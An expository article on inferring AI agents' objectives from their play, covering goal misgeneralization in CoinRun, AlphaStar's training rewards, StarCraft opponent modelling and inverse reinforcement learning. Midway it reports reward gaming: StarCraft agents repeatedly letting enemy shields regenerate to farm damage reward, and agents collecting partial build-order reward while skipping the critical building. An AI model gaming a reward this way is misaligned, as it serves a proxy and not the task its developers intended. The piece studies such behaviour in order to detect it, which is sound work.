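# Inferring an AI agent's true objective from its strategic play

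## Objectives, strategies and what an observer can see

Inferring an agent's objective from its play means using a record of its moves to work out what it was trying to achieve. Economists do this with shoppers, psychologists do it with people and animals, and AI researchers now do it with programs that play poker, negotiate, or command armies in a video game. This is difficult because a move depends on the player's information, its skill and its expectations about the other players, as well as on what it wants.

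Suppose poker player A folds (gives up the hand and any chips already bet on it) every time player B raises. A may have had bad cards each time. A may be cautious, preferring small certain losses to large uncertain ones. A may be a weak player who overrates B's hands. Or A may want B to win because the two have agreed to share the profits, and folding passes chips to B. All four explanations fit the same folds, and an observer can distinguish them only by seeing what A does with a strong hand or when player C makes the same raise. Only caution and the wish to help B concern A's objective, since bad cards are a matter of circumstance and weak play reflects limited ability.

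### The basic terms

An agent's *objective* is what its choices aim at, expressed as a numerical payoff for each outcome. Machine-learning researchers usually call this number reward, and economists call it utility. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that the number means nothing by itself, because every payoff can be multiplied by the same positive constant, or have the same constant added to it, without changing the agent's preferences.

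The objectives that payoffs can represent also depend on whether the payoffs are assigned to each choice or to the whole game. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice in a row and wants the two choices to match. No scheme that assigns a separate payoff to each choice can represent this preference. The combined total for left-left and right-right equals the combined total for left-right and right-left, so the two matching pairs cannot both score higher than the two mixed ones. Abel and Ho report a general theorem to the same effect for rewards that depend only on the latest state. A payoff for the whole game avoids this problem.

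A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to choose a move in each situation. In a game, it is also called a strategy. An observer sees moves sampled from the policy and wants to infer the agent's objective from them.

A *best response* is a policy that earns the most, on average, against what the other players are doing. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, use a simple game of hide-and-seek. Two players choose at the same moment between action 0 and action 1. The seeker gets +1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ, and the hider gets the reverse. A seeker who believes the opponent will choose 1 with probability *q* can expect 2*q* − 1 from choosing 1 and 1 − 2*q* from choosing 0, so 1 is the better choice whenever *q* is above one half. A hider with the same belief should choose 0. Because the best move depends on both belief and objective, an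 observer who sees a player choose 1 without knowing its role cannot tell a seeker who expects a 1 from a hider who expects a 0.

Hide-and-seek is a *zero-sum* game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. In a *mixed-motive* game, the players' interests partly agree. For example, a buyer and a seller both prefer a deal to no deal but disagree about the price. With three or more players, even a zero-sum game allows alliances, so A might have a reason to feed chips to B.

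An *equilibrium* (or Nash equilibrium) is a set of policies in which no player gains by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, if one player chooses rock half the time and the other two options a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, earning a quarter of a point per round on average. If both players choose each option a third of the time, every alternative earns zero on average, so neither gains by switching. An observer cannot distinguish a player at this equilibrium from one that picks at random because it does not care who wins.

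*A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) divides the state of a game into a part that the modeller can observe and a part that it cannot. The survey puts the opponent's plans and intentions in the unobservable part, so by its definition even chess has hidden information.

Last, a *value function* gives the future payoff that a player can expect from a position. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it, for a policy π and a starting position *s*₀, as

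V^π(*s*₀) = E[ R(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γR(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²R(*s*₂, *a*₂) + … ],

where R is the reward, each action *a* comes from π, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Game-playing programs usually learn an estimate of this quantity. A position can have a high value without being something the agent wants for its own sake, since it may simply lead to reward later.

### Three senses of "true objective"

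An agent's "true objective" can mean the reward developers used to train it, the goal that best predicts its behaviour across situations, or a goal it represents internally and acts on. These may differ.

The training reward is the simplest to state, because somebody wrote it down. The behavioural goal is harder to explain. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a measure. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, which walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. They model a mouse that gets +1 for cheese and −1 for none, and that chooses the better move more often but not always. They then adjust how reliably the model chooses the better move until it fits the observed behaviour best. The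 fitted model gives the observed moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's degree of goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always walks to the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69, and so does one that always walks away from it, because the score depends on how well the cheese explains the behaviour, whether or not the mouse likes cheese.

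A represented goal has to be found inside the system. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues looked for one in a language model writing programs in several steps. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) whose combined output encodes the next step, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. Three tokens before the model began writing a step, a description decoded from these heads matched what it then wrote in at least 90% of cases. When the researchers transplanted the encoding into a program in another language, the model wrote the same operation in that language's code in up to 96% of cases. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar intervention on an agent that moves around a grid, in which editing its internal plan for particular squares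 changed the route it then took. Both results concern short-term plans, and in the programming study the prompt had listed the steps. An ultimate objective not stated in the prompt would be harder to find.

The three senses differed in one well-known agent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end. This behaviour suggested the objective "move right" rather than the one rewarded in training.

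The agent's learned value function suggested yet another objective. It rated positions at the end of the level far above the others, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value function gave its highest scores to positions just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. Whether the value function counts as the agent's represented goal is debatable, since in this kind of training it evaluates positions and does not choose moves. The reward did not determine the behavioural goal either. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it.

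An agent's play is the most direct evidence of its behavioural goal. It is poor evidence of the training reward, because someone who watched only the altered levels would never guess that the agent had been rewarded for reaching coins. Play can suggest a represented goal but cannot confirm one, for two reasons given by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. An agent may pursue a task as hard as it can and still fail because it lacks the ability, and an agent with an unwanted goal may behave well because good behaviour serves that goal for now.

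Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that even the behavioural goal is an objective fact. They ask how an observer would distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin or within a certain time. They also imagine two mice competing for cheese. One walks away from it, and the other must decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but once an observer has fixed a list of candidate objectives at a chosen level of detail, which candidate predicts the agent better is still an empirical question, which can be tested against facts such as whether A folded strong hands to B.

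### Predicting a move, predicting a response, naming a goal

"Working out" an agent can mean predicting its next move in familiar conditions, predicting what it will do in a situation unlike any in the record, or identifying its goal. Predicting the next move is often the easiest. A tally of how often A has folded to B predicts the next fold quite well, whichever of the four explanations is correct. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is to go right end up in the same place, so an observer can tell them apart only in an altered level.

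Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that this gap can survive unlimited data. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each works out for its current patients. It then has to treat new patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. Two models of the world can agree on everything seen so far and still differ about these patients. The first treatment succeeds for 20% of them and the second for 80% under one model, while the rates are 80% and 40% under the other. An observer who has predicted every past choice therefore still cannot say which treatment the AI will pick for the new patients.

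Both versions of the AI have the same goal, to make patients well, and differ only in their beliefs about blood pressure. So identifying the goal does not guarantee a correct prediction in a new situation either, unless the observer also knows the agent's beliefs.

New situations help to tell a goal from a habit. Abel and Ho describe the standard test from animal psychology, in which a rat learns the way to water in a maze and the water is then moved. If the rat soon stops going to the old spot, psychologists take this as evidence that it was after the water, but if it keeps going there, habit is the better explanation. Arghal and colleagues found a less clear case with a language model that steered through a grid towards a goal square. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters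 of its mistaken moves went towards the key. An observer could predict this attraction to the key quite well and still not know whether to call it a minor objective or a distraction. The researchers treat it as a distraction.

Good play also doesn't show that a player has understood its opponent. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on hide-and-seek histories labelled with suitable moves, and its winnings rose in both roles against the opponent in the training data. But its forecasts of the opponent's choices in six recorded matches had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from always forecasting "one half". The much stronger GPT-5.4 had a related weakness. It did worse than a constant guess when it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from the history. When the researchers supplied those beliefs, its choices matched the best available action 96.3%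 of the time, up from 66.7%.

Explicitly inferring another agent's goal can improve an agent's play. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) put two agents on a grid with coins of three colours and secretly assigned each agent a colour. Both gained points for coins of either assigned colour and lost points for the third, so each needed to know the other's colour. Their agent inferred its partner's colour by finding which one would have led it to make the same moves itself. It scored higher than agents that learned only to predict the partner's next action. The setup made inference easier, though, because there were only three possible goals and the partner had no reason to hide its own.

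### Opponent modelling and inverse reinforcement learning

*Opponent modelling* means building a model of another player from its behaviour. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) describes the general form as a model that takes in part of the history of play and predicts something about the player, such as its next action, a broad type like "aggressive", or its goal. The paper traces the idea to early game theory, where in George Brown's "fictitious play" of 1951 each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each move as often as it has in the past. The name comes from competitive games such as chess. Chess programs long assumed a faultless opponent, until researchers noticed that a program could do better by exploiting the weaknesses of real ones. Because of this history, the field has prioritised prediction over explanation, since a modeller who wants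 to win needs good predictions and can often do without knowing why the opponent plays as it does.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer payoffs from behaviour. It looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal, or nearly so, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964) addresses a related problem, how to find every performance measure under which a given control rule would be optimal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem for learning agents in 1998, partly to model humans and animals, and he and Andrew Ng gave the first algorithms two years later in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also found that many rewards fit the same behaviour, which remains a problem for the field. A reward of zero everywhere,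 for example, fits any behaviour. IRL is attractive, as Arora and Doshi explain, because a reward carries over to new conditions better than a policy does. A small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless without changing the preferences behind it. When several players respond to one another, each player's moves also depend on the others' payoffs, and inferring those payoffs is called *inverse game theory*.

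### Poker, Diplomacy and StarCraft II

In Texas hold'em, the most studied form of poker, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the table. The pot goes to the best hand or to the last player who has not folded. Players win by gaining chips in a cash game and by outlasting the others in a tournament, so the same fold can be wrong in one and right in the other. The record contains every bet and every shared card, but usually only the private cards that players showed at the end, so it often lacks the folded hands that would settle what A's objective is.

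Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. A player wins outright by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres, but the surviving players can also agree to a draw. Players can see all the pieces, but they can't see the others' private negotiations, or their orders until everyone reveals them at the same time. A full record includes the orders and, if the players negotiated in writing, their messages, so an observer can compare non-binding promises with the moves that followed.

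StarCraft II is a video game, usually between two players, who gather resources, build bases and raise armies in real time. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings or, more often, when the opponent concedes. During the match, a "fog of war" hides everything out of sight of a player's own units and buildings. The replay file stores each side's commands, and the game software can use them to reconstruct the whole match, so an observer can later see more than either player did at the time.

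## Telling an agent's plan from its goal in StarCraft

Before inferring an agent's objective, an observer needs a list of possible objectives. For AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program from the AI company DeepMind, that list needs to include more than winning the match. AlphaStar beat two professional players in December 2018 and reached the game's top league the following year. It was developed in a league of agents that trained by playing one another, and DeepMind rewarded them for several things besides the match result.

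A plan is a course of action, such as building flying units and attacking before the opponent can shoot them down, and a goal is the outcome it serves. Programs can now infer much of an opponent's plan from glimpses of its base, but the goal is harder to infer because players with different goals often build the same things.

### What DeepMind rewarded

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the version of AlphaStar that played anonymously against people online in 2019. Each agent began by imitating human players from 971,000 replays. It then learned by playing, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The researchers did not discount this reward, so a slow win counted as much as a quick one.

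The league's main agents could also earn rewards for following a human strategy. The researchers drew a strategy at random from the human replays and recorded its *build order*, the first 20 buildings and units in sequence. The agent received more reward when its build order was closer to the human one, as measured by *edit distance*, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. If the human order starts Gateway, Assimilator, Assimilator, Gateway and the agent builds Gateway, Assimilator, Gateway, the distance is one. A similar reward depended on how closely the agent matched the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared over the whole human game. Each of the two rewards was active with a probability of 25%.

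Training also penalized agents whenever their action probabilities differed from those of the agent that only imitated people. These additions made AlphaStar better at winning. In a simplified test, an agent trained with all of them reached a rating of 1540, compared with 149 for an agent trained without any human data.

The agents also trained against different opponents. A main agent played against itself and the rest of the league, with more matches against the players that beat it most often. A "main exploiter" trained only against the main agents, and a "league exploiter" looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. DeepMind's October post, *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that the developers created exploiters to expose the main agent's flaws, not to maximise the exploiters' own win rate against all players. But in training, an exploiter was still rewarded for winning matches against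 its particular set of opponents.

The agents that faced the two professionals came from an earlier league with more varied objectives. According to DeepMind's January post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), each agent in that league had its own learning objective, which could change during training. For example, one agent might have to beat a single competitor, and another might have to beat a range of competitors while building more of a particular unit.

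Newer agents can acquire preferences without any reward of this kind. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, built a StarCraft II player from language models, then trained it further on its own actions from games it had won, keeping those that preceded the largest gains in resources and army over the next 30 seconds. This raised its win rate against one of the game's built-in opponents from 55% to about 72%. The training could also have taught it to favour quick growth for its own sake, though nobody had specified a reward for growth.

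### What a viewer of the replays could have told

The AlphaStar leagues alone therefore give an observer at least five candidates. Each has a plausible rival explanation.

| What training favoured | What a viewer might see | What else would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning against everyone | Strong play against varied opponents | A side objective that rarely gets in the way of winning |
| Matching a human build order | A familiar human opening | The opening is strong |
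| Staying close to human play | Human habits throughout the match | The agent learned by imitation and never unlearned the habits |
| Building more of one unit | An army full of that unit | The unit works well against this opponent |
| Beating one particular opponent | A narrow trick that fails against others | A weak player with one good idea |

AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 in the December matches, so a viewer could have concluded that it was not trying to lose and was unlikely to be indifferent to the result. Finer distinctions between objectives would have been difficult even for experts. Komincz remarked on the agent's "very human style of gameplay", while Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, another professional, described the later version as having "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". Both remarks are about style, and either could be true of an agent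 that cared only about winning. A viewer might have inferred from Komincz's remark that the agent had a reason to play like a human. That would have been close to the truth about its training, but imitation alone could have produced the same style.

The replays of the online games are also hard to interpret. The agents had no assigned build order in those games, so they could not earn a bonus for following one. They may still have shown habits that the bonus had taught them, in which case a viewer would have been looking for the purpose of a move that no longer earned a reward.

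DeepMind drew the agents for the professional matches from the league without replacement, so successive games could come from different agents with different learning objectives. MaNa noticed different strategies in almost every game. Someone who treated the five games as one player's record might have mistaken several agents for a single versatile one and averaged their objectives together.

### Recovering a plan through the fog of war

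Most research on inferring an opponent's strategy in StarCraft assumes a player's limited view, in which the fog of war hides whatever scouts haven't found. Someone watching a replay can see the whole map.

Synnaeve and Bessière (2011), in *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft*, tried to infer which buildings an opponent had, using the original StarCraft of 1998. They called a set of buildings a "build tree" and learned from 8,806 replays which trees skilled players use and when. For each possible tree, their model computes

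P(tree | time, sightings) ∝ P(time | tree) × P(tree) × C,

where C is 1 if the tree contains every building that the scouts have seen and 0 if it does not. A sighting therefore eliminates all the trees without that building, and the clock helps to choose among those that remain. This works because people use few of the trees that the rules allow. Players of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, used only 346 in the replays.

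The researchers then hid some of the sightings at random. With 30% missing, the model's most probable tree differed from the real one by 0.67 buildings on average, compared with 0.54 when nothing was missing. When the model predicted future buildings, its predictions, weighted by probability, stayed within one building of the truth for the next 2.9 buildings on average, compared with about 0.75 for the single most probable prediction.

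The model does not use a scout's failure to find something as evidence. *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues, 2012) does, using a dynamic Bayes net, a probability model that tracks hidden quantities over time. It divides a match into 30-second steps. At each step the opponent is in one of 30 hidden "strategy" states, which determines how likely the opponent is to build each type of unit and in what numbers. The net adds new units to the survivors from the previous step to get a total. It then estimates how many of these a scout would notice, given how much of the opponent's two main building areas the scout has seen.

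The last part makes an absence informative. Suppose the opponent is as likely as not to have a certain building, and a scout's chance of noticing it equals the share of the base it has seen. If the scout sees 80% of the base and doesn't find the building, the probability that it exists falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the scout sees only 20% of the base, the probability falls to 44%. The real model also allows for units that cluster together, since a scout who misses one worker has probably missed most of them.

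Hostetler and colleagues trained and tested the model on 509 replays of games between Protoss and Terran, the game's human race. They compared it with a simple method that predicted average unit counts. Once scouting began, their model was better at estimating the numbers of the two basic Protoss military units. For most of the opening, it was worse at estimating the number of workers, which varies little from game to game.

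One match shows how such an inference develops. The Protoss player was preparing a "Reaver drop", in which an aircraft carries a powerful ground unit, the Reaver, behind enemy lines to kill workers. About three minutes in, a scout saw a Robotics Facility, which can lead to several kinds of unit. The model assigned a higher probability to the standard next building than to the one needed for Reavers. Two minutes later, a scout saw the building needed for Reavers, which has no other use, and the estimated probability of a Reaver rose considerably. The Reaver appeared about half a minute later. The researchers chose this match partly because the scouting had gone unusually well.

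### Using the inferred plan to play better

AlphaStar had no separate component for predicting what its opponent was doing. Huang, Wu and colleagues observed in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that it rarely scouted effectively and lost to uncommon strategies such as an early rush with defensive cannons. Their program, ROA-Star, has a two-part opponent model. An *encoder* compresses everything the agent has seen of the enemy so far into a short list of numbers. A *decoder* uses the list to predict what the agent cannot see, including how many of each unit the enemy has, which technologies it is researching and where its important buildings are. The researchers trained both parts on human replays, where they could check the predictions against the hidden information. They then kept the encoder unchanged and gave its output to the agent as it learned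 to play.

They also paid the agent for scouting. Let H(*t*) measure how badly the model predicts the opponent's true state at time *t*. The reward for the next 30 seconds is

max(H(*t*) − H(*t*_min), 0),

where *t*_min is the moment in that period when the prediction is best. An agent therefore earns more by sending a unit to look at something that improves the prediction. It loses nothing if the prediction gets worse, since matches naturally become harder to predict as they go on.

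To test these additions, Huang and colleagues trained two versions of their own copy of AlphaStar for five days each, one with the additions and one without. They played both versions against four opponents with fixed strategies. Against one strategy built around Stalkers, a mobile Protoss ground unit, the win rate rose from 22% to 52%. The other gains were between 6 and 10 percentage points. Since the improved version had both the opponent model and the scouting reward, the comparison does not separate their effects.

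The paper's appendix reports the model's mean average precision on 3,000 human replays that the researchers had set aside. It was 0.73 for technologies under research and 0.75 for buildings hidden outside the opponent's own base. This measure, which suits rare events, reaches 1 when the model ranks every real case above every false one, while random guessing scores about the share of real cases. The predictions were therefore good but far from certain.

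The encoder's output also took time to become useful. When the researchers plotted it for matches against four different opponents, the opponents were indistinguishable after 30 seconds because all of them had built only workers. The outputs for different opponents still overlapped in the third minute but were clearly separate by the sixth. An observer can't infer even a plan until the players have had a reason to act differently.

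### Why one plan serves many goals

None of these models contains a payoff. They predict buildings, units and technologies, and the researchers check these predictions against what the opponent really had. Even the hidden "strategy" in Hostetler and colleagues' model is a tendency to produce certain units. A player who wants to win, a player practising an opening and an agent with a bonus for building Reavers could all have the same tendency.

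This is enough for an opponent, who can prepare for a Reaver without knowing why the agent is building one. Similarly, three leading professionals each played ROA-Star 20 times and could study replays during the breaks. The agent led at first, but its advantage shrank as the players learned its habits, and it finished with 32 wins in 60 games. The players needed to find its weaknesses, and knowing its reward function would have helped them little.

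A player usually scouts because information helps it win. ROA-Star was also rewarded directly for scouting, so its scouting could serve two objectives at once. To separate them, an observer would need to find a situation in which more scouting no longer improved the chance of winning, and see whether the agent kept scouting.

Building many Stalkers is stronger evidence that an agent has a goal besides winning when Stalkers are a poor way to win. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is equally likely to want only to win or to also have a bonus for building Stalkers. Against an opponent who is vulnerable to Stalkers, an agent that wants only to win builds many of them in 60% of games, and an agent with the bonus does so in 90%. Seeing many Stalkers in one such game raises the probability of the bonus from 50% to 60%. Against an army that is very good at destroying Stalkers, the agent that wants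 only to win builds many of them in just 5% of games, while the agent with the bonus still does so in 90%. Seeing many Stalkers in one of these games raises the probability of the bonus from 50% to about 95%.

A change of plan is also weak evidence of a change of goal. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent whose only goal is to win should change its army when its opponent changes. Across AlphaStar's entire league, Vinyals and colleagues counted around three million such circles of three players, each beating the next in at least 70% of games.

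Players may also disguise a plan. Synnaeve and Bessière mention professionals who collect gas early, which suggests they are preparing advanced units, and then attack immediately with basic ones. The researchers considered such feints a hard problem for their model. But such a feint hides only the plan. The opponent already knows that the player wants to win, so detecting the feint reveals nothing new about the player's objective.

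### When play exposes the reward

Sometimes an agent's behavior makes little sense as a way to win but good sense under another reward. A well-documented example comes from a set of small StarCraft II battles that researchers use to study cooperation, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) says the aim is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, plus a bonus for victory. A simpler option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

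Protoss units have shields that recover over time, and damage to a shield counted towards the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, includes one from Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the benchmark. He reports that when the agents had an opportunity to destroy a Protoss unit, they repeatedly let its shields recover and then damaged them again.

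Suppose an enemy has 50 points of health and 50 points of shield. If the agents destroy it immediately, they deal 100 points of damage. If they let its shield refill three times before destroying it, they deal 250. Under the simpler reward, the delay would earn nothing and give the enemy more time to fight back. So the behaviour is good evidence that the agents' payoff included something besides victory. It does not show that victory was worth nothing to them, since they could collect the extra damage and still earn the bonus for winning.

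Samvelyan knew what the reward was, but an observer who had not seen the reward function would have had to consider other explanations. Poor play could also leave an enemy alive, although the repeated cycle and the missed opportunities count against that explanation. The agent might also prefer long battles. An agent with that preference might leave the enemy alone once its shields had recovered, whereas an agent rewarded for damage has to keep attacking.

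The shields happened to make the two objectives, dealing damage and winning, lead to different behavior. The same reward would have been much harder to detect against enemies that neither heal nor recover, because the total available damage is then fixed and dealing all of it destroys the enemy. An agent collecting damage would therefore look like one trying to win.

AlphaStar's build-order reward had a similar weakness. When Huang and colleagues used it to train agents on unfamiliar human strategies, the agents tended to build the common units on the list and skip the critical ones, which earned them part of the reward without carrying out the strategy. On six difficult build orders, agents trained with this reward had a 0% success rate at building the last item in its proper place. A revised reward that gave nothing after the first mistake, combined with extra training on the item where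 the agent went wrong, raised the success rate to between 50% and 80%. For a viewer, an army without the one building its strategy depends on would be a useful clue that the agent was being rewarded for the rest of the list.

### Attempts to infer the reward itself

In both cases the researchers already knew the reward. Methods for estimating an unknown reward from StarCraft play are much less developed, and no work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done it for an agent playing the full game.

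*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the nearest recent work, uses one of the small battles, in which two allied agents fight a single, stronger enemy. One ally knows the true reward and the best way to cooperate. The other must infer its partner's reward while fighting beside it. It finds a reward that makes the partner's observed moves as likely as possible, then adjusts its own play. The researchers could not infer the enemy's reward directly because the software did not expose the enemy's state or actions.

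The learner's average score was 18.87, compared with 19.01 for agents that knew the true rewards from the start, and its win rate approached theirs. This is weak evidence that it had recovered its partner's objective, because the two allies shared the same reward and a rival method that simply assumed this scored 18.94. The learner's high score shows that the inferred reward led to good cooperation in this battle, but not that the reward was correct or would predict the partner's behaviour in another battle.

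Work on other combat games has used inferred rewards mainly to classify players. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) generated combat data from three predefined strategies and showed that the recovered rewards could be used to distinguish them. *Scouting By Reward* (2026) applies the idea to professional players of the shooting game Counter-Strike 2, using about 30 clips from five players. An inferred reward can usefully label a player's style without matching the player's goal. For example, an aggressive player and a cautious one may receive different inferred rewards even though both are trying to win.

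AlphaStar would allow a more demanding test, since DeepMind has published replays of its matches and a description of its training. However, the public online games come from the main agents. The exploiter agents would be more informative because they trained to beat only certain opponents, and an observer could check whether their play reveals this.

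## Working backwards from moves to payoffs

To estimate an objective from moves, an observer needs a model of choice, which is a rule giving the probability of each move for an agent with a given objective. The observer then looks for the objectives that make the recorded moves likely. Models of choice differ mainly in how well they assume the agent plays. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated payoffs will be wrong no matter how many moves are recorded.

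### Comparing a short list of candidates

The simplest case is a short list of possible objectives, each of which gives a probability for every move. Bayes' rule then says

P(objective | moves) ∝ P(objective) × P(move 1 | objective) × P(move 2 | objective) × …

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to the objective before seeing any moves. Each later factor is the probability that an agent with that objective would make that move in that situation. The observer computes the product for every candidate objective, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to one.

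Suppose an agent on a grid is collecting coins of one colour, and an observer thinks orange, cyan and red are equally likely. The agent makes three moves. An agent seeking orange would make each move with probability 0.6, one seeking cyan with 0.2 and one seeking red with 0.3. Multiplying across the three moves gives 0.216 for orange, 0.008 for cyan and 0.027 for red. Dividing each product by their sum raises the probability of orange from 33% to 86% and lowers red to 11% and cyan to 3%.

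After 30 such moves, the odds of orange against red would be about a billion to one. An observer shouldn't fully trust these odds, because they depend on 30 assumed probabilities. The calculation also compares only the listed candidates. If the agent takes whichever coin is nearest, one of the three colours will still look most likely.

In the coin game described earlier, Raileanu and colleagues took the move probabilities from the inferring agent's own policy. That policy is a neural network whose inputs are the position, the agent's own goal and its guess at the partner's goal, and whose output includes a probability for each move. To interpret a move by its partner, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess at the partner's goal, in ten small steps, to make the partner's last move more probable. The agent begins each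 game with equal weight on all the colours, repeats the adjustment whenever the partner moves, and acts on the colour that currently has the most weight. This method gives a running best guess instead of a full set of probabilities, but it is quick enough to use during a game in which each player has only ten moves.

The shortcut assumes that the partner would act as the agent would if it had the same goal. That was reasonable in the experiment, where both agents learned the same way. A clumsier partner that drifted towards red coins by mistake would look like one whose goal was to collect them.

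### One agent acting alone

An observer can't list every candidate when the objective could be any set of payoffs. The algorithms that Ng and Russell published in 2000 use inequalities instead. They assume that the agent acts optimally and that the observer knows how each action changes the situation. The action that the agent chose in a situation *s* must then have been at least as good as the alternatives:

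Q(*s*, chosen action) ≥ Q(*s*, any other action),

where Q is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then continues with its usual policy. Because the policy is fixed, Q is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Each inequality is therefore linear, and ordinary optimisation software can find rewards that satisfy them all.

Suppose an agent can end a run by reaching place A, for a reward of *a*, or place B, for a reward of *b*, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. From one starting point, B is one step further away than A, and the agent goes to B. So 0.9*b* ≥ *a*, and *b* is at least 1.11*a*. From another starting point, B is three steps further away than A, and the agent goes to A. So *a* ≥ 0.9³*b*, and *b* is at most 1.37*a*. If *a* is positive, the agent values B 1.11 to 1.37 times as much as A.

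Rewards of zero everywhere fit any behaviour, so Ng and Russell chose the rewards that make the agent's actions better than the next-best ones by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This is a sensible way to pick one answer, but it is not evidence that the agent has those rewards.

Mistakes are a more serious problem. An optimal agent would go sometimes to A and sometimes to B from the same starting point only if it were indifferent between them there. If the agent slips just once from each starting point, an observer who assumes it is optimal must conclude both that *a* = 0.9*b* and that *a* = 0.73*b*, which is possible only if both rewards are zero.

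*Maximum entropy IRL*, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for mistakes by making better paths more likely instead of certain. When actions have predictable results, it assumes that

P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path).

If an agent takes one of two paths 80% of the time, it takes that path four times as often as the other, so the estimated rewards differ by log 4, or about 1.39. If we assumed the agent always acted optimally, the same record would imply that it valued both paths equally.

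The name "maximum entropy" comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The method looks for the most spread-out probabilities that still reproduce certain averages in the record, such as the number of coins collected per run, and these probabilities have the exponential form. To fit the rewards, a program guesses the value of each feature, such as a coin or a minute of delay, and computes the averages that the guess implies. It then raises the value of any feature that appears more often in the record than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats until the averages match.

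### Why a game is different

These methods treat the agent's surroundings as fixed. Inverse game theory instead looks for payoffs that explain all the players' strategies together. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes the standard target as an "inverse Nash equilibrium", a set of payoffs for which the observed strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

In an example game, two players, Row and Column, choose Heads or Tails at the same time. An observer knows all the payoffs except *x*, the amount Row gets if both choose Heads. In each cell below, Row's payoff comes first.

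| | Column plays Heads | Column plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Heads** | *x*, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that Row plays Heads and *q* the probability that Column does. Heads earns Row *qx* on average, and Tails earns 1 − *q*. Row wants to match and Column wants to differ, so neither can settle on one option in a Nash equilibrium. Both must choose at random, which makes sense only if a player's two options earn the same on average. For Row, this means *qx* = 1 − *q*, so *q* = 1/(1 + *x*). For Column, Heads earns 1 − *p* and Tails earns *p*, so *p* must be one half.

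Row therefore plays Heads half the time whether *x* is 1 or 100, so watching only Row reveals nothing about how much Row wants the prize. Column's moves do reveal it, because Column plays Heads half the time if *x* is 1 but one time in ten if *x* is 9.

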